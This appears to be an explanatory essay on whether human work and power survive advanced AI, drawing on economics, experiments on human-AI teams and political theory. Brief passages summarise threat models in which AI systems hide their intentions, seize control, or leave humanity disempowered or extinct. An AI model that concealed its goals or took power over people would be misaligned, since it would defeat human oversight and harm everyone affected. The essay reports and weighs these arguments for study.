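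Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because inventors keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people came to want cars and smartphones. Advanced AI could speed up this invention. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

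Imas thinks performers are too narrow a comparison, since the relational sector includes care and education. He also argues that factory-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones when most households could afford nothing else, and that richer households may choose differently. Trammell grants that people have found few substitutes for nurses, teachers and hairdressers, but he attributes this to the limits of machines rather than to customers' attachment to humans.

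Trammell has the stronger argument here, because we cannot infer from the growth of services what customers would do once machines were equally good. Research by the economist Joachim Hubmer also supports Trammell's caution. Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. But labour's share of national income still fell as firms found new uses for capital.

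Human services also take up customers' time. Someone might enjoy a play but still turn down a free ticket because a machine could offer a much better evening. In that case, lowering the price of human services would not attract customers. Trammell's point applies less to care that people cannot postpone, since a patient in hospital has plenty of time for a nurse.

### Do buyers pay more for a human?

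Experiments can test whether people value human involvement for its own sake. In one by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-generated one gained 21%. Imas thinks this is because buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. In earlier experiments, he and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they knew others could not have it.

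This is useful evidence for limited-edition art, but exclusivity is a poor basis for mass employment. If millions of people could each have a human barista, having one would no longer set anybody apart. The wider relational sector would have to depend on people enjoying each other's company.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no sign that buyers valued human involvement in computer games. They recruited 1,025 people for three studies. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and a separate AI model designed games using the same agent. Other participants then stated how much real money they would pay to play each game for at least a minute.

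In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Buyers also offered more for the AI's games than for those of professional designers and other creative workers. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when a label told them. This 0.8-cent difference was too small to distinguish from chance, even though buyers who saw the labels remembered them correctly for 93% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

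These results are evidence against the idea that a "human-made" label will protect ordinary creative work. They are less relevant to nursing or teaching, where the customer spends time with the worker. The buyers never met the designers, and even the human-designed games contained code written by AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers might care more if they knew the producer.

In some settings customers would rather deal with a machine. *Human or Robot?* (2025) describes research in which people buying embarrassing products, such as medicine for a sexual disease, preferred a robot because they felt less judged. Customers of luxury services were keener on human staff, partly because they wanted to feel superior to whoever served them. This could keep some people employed, but it isn't the warm human connection that Imas has in mind.

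### Can a machine replace being human?

The central dispute is whether people value some work partly because a human does it. Imas told Patel that horses lost their work because people cared only about the result, such as a ploughed field or a completed journey. His argument works only if replacing a person makes the service worth less, and he accepts that it fails if this is true of too few jobs.

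Restrepo expects enough compute to make up for a missing human touch. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best humans, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. In his model, a patient's preference for a person means only that the machine needs more compute to provide equally good treatment. The preference therefore raises the limit on what a human therapist can charge but doesn't remove it.

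Extra compute would not help someone who wants a human witness at their wedding or a human opponent at chess, so his limit on wages would not apply to such services. Therapy is harder to classify, because some patients want to feel better and others want another person to understand them.

#### Would the preference last?

People's preferences may also change. Susskind suggests that audiences could come to admire music because an AI composed it, and that most people would accept a machine doctor if it became sufficiently better than a human one. Children who grow up confiding in AI may not share their grandparents' feelings about it.

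*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a short conversation can change what people want. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Across three studies, 63% to 76% chose the AI. In two of them, a random draw then decided whom each participant talked to for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to an AI also made people who had originally wanted a human more likely to choose AI.

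Participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have faded. But Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Preferences shifted towards AI when the conversations were personal. At the start of that study, more people had preferred a human for personal matters, perhaps because they were thinking of friends or therapists rather than strangers. The experiments therefore suggest that AI can compete with a sympathetic stranger, but they don't show that it can replace a close friend.

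Imas suggested to Patel that evolution would help the preference last, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, natural selection would have little effect in fifty years, which is only about two generations. Upbringing and habit can change preferences much faster.

### Where citizens might insist on a human

Citizens can keep a human in a job even if customers would choose a machine. A country might require human judges to pass sentence, for example, although many defendants would prefer a faster and more consistent AI. Some people think only a human can take responsibility for such a decision. Others think someone who loses their freedom deserves to be judged by a fellow human.

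Susskind distinguishes these beliefs from objections about quality. A sufficiently good AI would satisfy people who want human judges because they make fairer decisions or explain them better, but not people who think a machine has no right to judge a human. Still, he expects this second view to become harder to defend as the machines' results improve. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment planned for about 1,500 American adults, includes questions about how well AI would have to perform before people would let it make such decisions.

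Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automation across 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with today's AI, and in 58% when they imagined AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a person. According to Harvard D3, respondents still rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when told the AI would be better, faster and cheaper.

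Objecting in a survey is easy, however, and people may behave differently when they need help. Respondents rejected AI therapists, yet most participants in Shi and colleagues' studies chose to discuss their feelings with an AI. Someone may sincerely oppose replacing therapists and still talk to a chatbot late at night.

Trammell told Patel he thinks rules reserving work for human judges, jurors and legislators are "transitional". Political systems have changed many times, and he expects systems run by AI to outcompete the others if they become much more efficient. This change might take longer than fifty years, because the officials whose jobs are at stake would have a say in the rules. But the rules would directly protect few jobs, since a country needs far fewer judges than nurses or shop workers.

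### How many jobs, and at what pay?

Imas says the relational sector already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. This figure counts everyone in the relevant occupations, even though they spend some of their hours on paperwork and other tasks that customers would happily leave to a machine. He told Lichtenberg that doctors' and teachers' jobs are now half relational. If that were true of all 50 million jobs, and AI did the other half of the work, 25 million people could provide the same amount of human contact. Customers would have to want twice as much of it to keep everyone employed.

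Buyers might well want more human service than they get now, because many patients would like longer with their doctor and many parents would like smaller classes, but somebody has to pay for it. Patel points out that when people buy automated goods, the money leaves the part of the economy in which humans serve each other. Machines don't buy coffee from baristas, so the money comes back only if their owners spend it on human services. Many of the richest people reinvest most of their wealth instead.

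Pay would also depend on how many people wanted the same work. Customers who wanted a person could choose among everyone who had lost a job elsewhere. Trained nurses and famous musicians might still do well, but a job that required little beyond being human would attract many applicants. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier asks how people would get these relational jobs. Imas's own answer depends on how quickly change comes, because workers and institutions need time to adapt. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, still thinks that demand for human work could gradually decline.

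Sharing the income from AI more widely would improve the prospects for relational work. A few rich owners can use only so many nurses, teachers and personal chefs, but millions of people with a modest income from capital could pay for one another's time.

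## Could people stay useful by supervising machines or merging with them?

The economy might still need people after machines overtake them, as long as machines work better with people than without them. People could supervise the machines or tell them what to make. Some writers expect people to upgrade themselves through brain implants, genetic selection or computer copies of their brains.

### AI as a normal technology

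The best-known case for supervision is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of AI as they would of any other tool. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

They also expect the change to take decades. In a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes four stages that move at different speeds, using software as his example.

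- Methods: language models improve, at present very quickly.
- Products: companies turn the models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
- Early adoption: programmers find out by trial and error how to work with the agents.
- Adaptation: firms, training and laws change to suit the technology.

Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage and has hardly begun, even in software. When electricity first reached factories, owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. It took 40 years to develop a better approach, which was to send power wherever they wanted it and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

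Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. Before AI, writing code was perhaps a third of the job. If so, an AI that wrote code instantly would let an engineer finish only one and a half times as many projects, because the other two-thirds of the work would take as long as before. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting.

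This helps explain why firms still employ engineers when code has become easy to produce, but it holds in the long run only if AI remains worse at deciding and delivering. Narayanan's evidence for this is mostly about reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is very useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but if it could fail on any of them, somebody has to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He hopes reliability will keep improving, which would leave supervisors fewer errors to catch.

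Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can leave people far behind at most tasks. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan treats chess as unusual because raw computation limits how well people play it. In medical research the limit is missing knowledge, and a faster mind would still have to wait for clinical trials. In other fields, he argues, people's performance depends more on learning and tools than on biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

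Narayanan and Kapoor's claims cover a much shorter period than fifty years. Narayanan says the shift from building to steering applies to "the next decade or two", and accepts that in some distant future people may be unable to keep up. In the original essay, and again in the guide, he and Kapoor say they do not know what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

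We also can't tell from slow adoption where the process ends. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology may spread gradually at first and still turn out unlike earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if the gradual path leads to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Both objections are fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect plenty of human work during the transition but little guidance on what happens afterward.

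### Telling AI what people want

Even a machine that could do everything would have to find out what people wanted. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach at King's Business School in London, start from this point in their Scientific American article *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*. They expect "human feedback provider" to be the last occupation AI replaces. For example, an AI would have to run experiments on people to work out exactly how much salt would make each mouthful of a meal most enjoyable. They think this job would also end once a computer understood people completely.

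Some of this work takes skill. A hospital manager who commissions a new records system has to know what nurses do on a night shift, which rules apply and which mistakes would be dangerous. But an AI that could do all useful work could interview the nurses and write the specification itself. It would still need them to tell it their preferences, but that takes no special skill.

Having preferences doesn't guarantee a wage either. A patient tells the doctor where it hurts and then pays the doctor, because the patient benefits from the answer. Companies pay people to take part in drug trials and market research, where the answers help the company serve others. But companies need only a sample of people, and they can learn a lot for free by watching what customers choose. Giving feedback could therefore provide some paid work, but it seems unlikely to support billions of people.

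*Don't write off human labor yet* is more hopeful, and finds hints in labour data that demand is growing for people who specify what they want. Its argument requires that humans still direct what the economy produces. People with money or authority do this as customers or bosses, so the argument depends on people keeping their income and power by some other means.

### Does a person with a machine beat a machine?

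Supervision keeps people useful only if a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Chess players have the longest experience of working with machines in this way. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in which both used computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than skill at chess.

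The advantage did not last, because programs became so strong that a human partner could add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, most top-level games now end in draws. People seem to have stopped clearly improving on the best programs ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory.

#### The 2024 meta-analysis

Experiments on tasks other than chess have also found that partnerships between people and AI often disappoint. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

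They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means one group scored half a standard deviation higher on average. In the table, a positive number means the team did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 |
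| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 |

AI helped people, but on average teams of people and AI did worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The teams showed a gain in creative tasks, but it came from only 34 comparisons and was too small to distinguish from zero.

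One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and the results show that working with a less accurate person can make an AI's answers worse. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate, but together they scored 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, while people scored 81% and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

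A little algebra shows why supervising gets harder as AI improves. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right alone, c the share of its mistakes that a supervisor corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the supervisor wrongly changes. Then

Team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A supervised AI beats the AI alone only if the supervisor corrects more answers than they spoil. This means (1 − a)c must be greater than a × f, where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its mistakes the supervisor corrects, and f is the share of its right answers the supervisor spoils. Suppose the supervisor corrects 30% of the mistakes. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the supervisor helps as long as they spoil fewer than about one in nine of its right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the limit is one in 30, and at 99% it is about one in 330. Very few people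 are that careful, and the employer also has to pay the supervisor.

But a measure of accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some do far more harm than others. A supervisor who reviewed only the most dangerous decisions might be worth a good salary for preventing one disaster in ten years. Some people would also have moral reasons for wanting a human to decide, even if that reduced accuracy.

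#### Newer experiments

The results look much the same for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.35. Teams did better where people and AI took different parts of the task, an approach most earlier experiments had not tried. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

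Poorly designed experiments may explain some of the disappointing results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 review had told participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, participants could not learn when to trust the AI. When they got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = 0.3). With explanations but no feedback, teams tended to do worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). No experiment had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

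Conversation may help as well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people using GPT-4o beat both. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying. In a second set of experiments, people who received AI advice but could not discuss it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

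This is the best recent evidence for partnership, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model that got 29% of the questions wrong. A person has much less room to help a model that gets nearly all of them right.

#### Medicine

Medicine is a fairer test of this partnership than a quiz, because doctors have long training and professional responsibility. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a trial that year, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

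The gap was larger for rare diseases. In *RareLens* (2026), an AI system working alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish. Physicians using it managed 10.0%, less than half the system's rate alone but far above the 0.8% for unaided physicians.

AI can also help novices a lot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But this comparison doesn't show how much the students improved on what the model could do alone, which an employer would want to know when deciding whether to hire them.

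Hospital records show how supervision can change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, with no change in patient deaths. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have been checking it less carefully.

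AI has moved further ahead of many doctors. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. These physicians were generalists, and the Korean news site iNews24 reports the objection that a hospital would give such cases to specialists. Still, earlier human-AI teams lost the most when the AI was far better than the people.

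#### Would a superintelligence want human partners?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. Some people reply that humans would at least offer a different point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI mind, which would differ from each other more than people do and use less energy.

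This is persuasive as a claim about efficiency. People would remain the best partners only if they contributed something that no machine could provide with fewer resources, and the experiments suggest that such contributions shrink as AI improves. People's own wishes are an exception, but they matter only to an AI that cares about satisfying them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI is unlikely to keep people around, because there are far more possible outcomes without a flourishing humanity than with one. This argument is weaker, because we can't judge how likely each outcome is by counting them. Developers train AI systems to behave in particular ways, though how well that works is a separate dispute. If people stayed in control, they could keep jobs for themselves even where a machine working alone would do better.

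### Brain implants and genetic selection

People might try to close the gap with AI by improving themselves. A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain so that a person can operate a machine without using their muscles, and some interfaces also send signals back. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, hopes a faster connection will let people keep pace with AI.

So far, brain-computer interfaces mainly restore lost abilities. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly but produced 62 words a minute through an implant. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

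A faster connection between brain and computer may not help much if the brain is slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten bits a second. If they are right, a healthy person who can already talk and type would gain little from sending thoughts directly to a computer. An implant might instead do some of the thinking, but then an employer might be paying for the implant's work rather than the person's.

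Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself. Parents who use IVF could choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 or 12 IQ points if genetic prediction became good enough. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that the predictors available then would add about 2.5 points.

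Even the larger gain would make little difference against a machine that can do everything. It would also arrive slowly, since a child conceived in 2030 would start work around 2050, while AI developers release better models every few months. Many parents would refuse to take part, and some countries would ban the practice.

### Emulated brains

Copying a brain into a computer would remove more of these limits. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines scanning a human brain in fine detail, modelling how each type of cell processes signals, and running the whole model on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would behave like the original person. Hanson calls such a model an "em", short for emulation.

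A brain emulation, or em, could compete where a biological person could not. Its owner could run it faster on better hardware, or copy a skilled emulated engineer a million times without training anyone. An em would also benefit directly from cheaper compute. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, one H100 chip has enough raw processing power for about two brains. If it performs 10^18, one brain would need about 500 chips. A detailed emulation might need much more, because it has to reproduce the brain's biology as well as its thinking.

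Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a working model needs, such as how each connection changes as the animal learns.

Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of AI can match people. Progress since 2016 has made this look less likely. If AGI comes first, ems will have to compete with software that isn't copied from a brain, and that software could be much cheaper to run. Advanced AI might help scientists build ems sooner, but by then there might be little demand for them.

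Success would not necessarily make anyone rich, either. Hanson expects competition to push ems' wages down to about the cost of running them, because anyone with permission could copy a good worker. Most ems would be copies of perhaps a few hundred unusually productive people. Biological humans would have to retire and live on their investments, and those without any could be in serious trouble. He thinks this era might last only one or two calendar years because ems would think and work so fast. He says little about what would follow.

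### Who would count as human?

Suppose that in 2080 ten billion ems, copied from a thousand people, do nearly all the work, while eight billion biological humans have none. Whether an earlier prediction that humans would still do most of the work was right would depend on whether ems count as human. Ems might remember a childhood and insist that they are human, but counting them as human would do little to help an unemployed bus driver who was never copied.

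Implants make the boundary harder to draw because they can change a person gradually. The woman who speaks through an implant is clearly human, and so is what she says. But an accountant's implant might contain an AI that prepares every set of accounts, leaving the accountant only to approve them. If an employer would pay just as much for the AI alone, the employer isn't really paying for the accountant.

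Forecasters of human work could deal with both cases by counting biological people and ems separately, and by estimating what an enhanced worker adds to the machine. They would have to choose these rules in advance. Otherwise, an optimist who counted ems as people and a pessimist who counted them as machines could both claim to have been right.

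## Would people keep power once their work was not needed?

People's power over firms, governments and culture comes partly from their work. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs short of money. If machines did all the work, people might still have an income and a vote, but they could no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike.

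### How people could lose power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting people to lose power. It describes people losing influence step by step as machines replace them in one role after another. Older warnings about AI usually involved machines seizing control suddenly, perhaps after hiding their intentions, but gradual disempowerment requires neither a plot by the machines nor a sudden jump in their abilities.

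The argument begins with the present, when economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

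People are both workers and customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. A coffee shop tries to please its customers because they have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms have more reason to please those owners than the former workers.

Few firms could hold back from replacing workers with AI, because a company that kept a person checking every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people, while AI comes with few such costs. Once firms and students expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to pay for training in it, so fewer people can compete when the machines arrive.

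A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd. With advanced AI, the government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and machines could staff its offices and guard its buildings. It could also use AI surveillance to break up a protest movement before it grew.

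Culture depends on people to adopt ideas and pass them on. A cult that starves its members eventually dies out, which limits the damage that the worst ideas can do. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because Sydney spread mostly through people who found it entertaining.

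#### Why one system might not rescue another

Voters who had lost their jobs could still vote to tax AI companies, so a healthy state might make up for an economy that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies also influence the state. They can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a company that has replaced its workers may have a lot to spend.

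Replacing people's lost income can also make them more dependent on the government's goodwill. Suppose AI takes everybody's job and the state pays everyone an income. Citizens would then have money, but an official who wanted to punish a troublesome town could threaten to stop its payments. The state would also have less need of its citizens' goodwill, because it would no longer depend on their taxes or have to keep them productive.

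Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide less and less of what happens. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, yet have little influence over the countries around them. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in human extinction.

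The argument for the milder outcome is stronger because it requires only that institutions respond less to people they don't need. The harsher outcome also requires that nobody with power cares enough to keep everyone else alive, even in an economy so rich that doing so would cost very little.

### AI revenue and oil revenue

Some governments already get much of their money from oil, without needing most of their citizens to work. Such governments have less reason to educate their people or ask for their consent, and political scientists call the result the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare income from AI with income from oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power.

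Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells and the ministries, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the work of the ministries too, and it would not run out. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to jobs that customers want a human to do. Most parents might prefer a human teacher, but a state with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

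Research on oil gives this comparison some support. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of scholarship arguing that oil states are more likely to be autocratic, to have weak bureaucracies, to suffer civil conflict and to grow slowly. These links don't prove that oil is to blame, because a badly run country may fail to build other industries and so depend on oil even if oil had done no harm.

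#### Equatorial Guinea

Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, and the country became a major oil producer in the 1990s. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who put the country's resource income at just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. A small circle around the president controls the money. Most people live in extreme poverty, and the state does little besides provide security. Child mortality fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

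Obiang was already a dictator before the oil boom, but oil gave him a large income that did not depend on his citizens' skills or consent, which made him even less accountable to them.

Oman had about the same resource income per person and was also ruled by a single autocrat throughout this period, yet its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Omanis also became much healthier without gaining much say in how their country was run, so good public services are weak evidence that people have power.

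#### Norway

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a press that watched the government closely. It saved much of the oil money in a public fund, which Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

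Norway's institutions have lasted more than fifty years since the country discovered oil, which is good evidence that a government does not have to abandon its people as soon as it has another source of money. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue. Most of the rest comes from an economy that people run, and Norway still needs them as nurses, soldiers and tax officials. Nobody knows whether its democracy would have survived if oil had paid for everything and machines had done all those jobs.

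The comparison fits some countries better than others. The United States and China have large AI companies to tax, but most countries do not. Governments in those other countries could lose the taxes that workers now pay and gain no other source of income.

### Who would own the machines?

Many optimists reply that people don't need to be useful if they own the machines and can vote. If labour's share of income falls close to zero, almost all income will go to the owners of capital, so it matters a great deal who they are.

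In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) measure current wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

| United States | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| All wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | well over 0.9 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% held no shares at all.

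Owning a home may not help people much in keeping power. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house is little use for making chips or robots. The land under it may not be worth much either, because most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

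They expect the best returns to come from new companies built around AI, and small savers can't buy shares in a company until it is listed on a stock market. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The trend has exceptions, such as Anthropic, which went public in November (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Small savers can now own part of it, though earlier investors have already benefited from several years of growth.

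Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a level such as 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep growing. In the past, growing inequality partly corrected itself, because adding machinery made workers more valuable and reduced the value of each additional machine. That correction would end once machines could operate without workers. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which has been to give modern equipment to underused workers.

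Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich, would be almost the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the argument, partly because it mixes up several separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. This is a fair complaint. The figures for current ownership are much more reliable than any prediction about fifty years of saving and taxation.

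A country could also spread ownership directly, as Norway has done. A fund of $300,000 per person would pay each person $9,000 a year at a 3% return. Few people could live on that in Oslo today, but it might be enough if machines made most goods very cheap.

### Would property and votes protect people?

Owning shares is useful only if somebody enforces the owner's rights. When a company refuses to pay its shareholders, a judge can order it to pay and officials can seize its assets. Today those judges and officials are people with homes and pensions of their own to protect. If machines did their jobs, small owners would have to trust whoever instructed the machines.

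Powerful people might defend everyone's property rights to protect their own. A court that let the government take a nurse's pension could let it take a billionaire's shares as well. But the rich and the poor share this interest only while the law treats them alike. A government could write a law that applied only to small holdings, and a company's controlling shareholders could find ways to reduce everyone else's stake.

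People may also lose power while keeping their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs, though many landowners stayed comfortable for generations. The example suggests that people who live off investments could likewise keep a good income without having much influence.

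The power to vote has already protected people whom no employer needs. Retired people do little paid work, but so many of them vote that few governments dare to cut their pensions.

But a retired person's vote matters because election officials count it, judges hear complaints about fraud, and soldiers would probably refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If machines replaced them all, a president who controlled the machines could ignore the result. Elections could also continue but give voters less control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters would still elect these politicians, but the politicians would understand little of what they signed.

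Redistribution has the same problem, so Imas would rather give people capital than a regular payment. The timing probably matters as much as the form. People have the most bargaining power while employers and armies still need them, so they would do better to secure a share of the capital before AGI than to ask for it afterwards.

#### AI agents that represent people

Everyone could also have an AI delegate, an agent that looks after its user's interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this as one way to help people keep up with machines. A tenant's delegate could read a long housing bill overnight, explain how it would affect her rent, and negotiate with the delegates of other tenants. Most tenants can't pay for that kind of help at present, though a property company can.

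Delegates would make up for a lack of time or expertise, but they would not make the parties equal. The property company would have delegates too, and might give them far more compute. The tenant would also have to trust the company that supplied hers. A ministry that could ignore the tenant without losing her taxes, labour or vote could also ignore her delegate.

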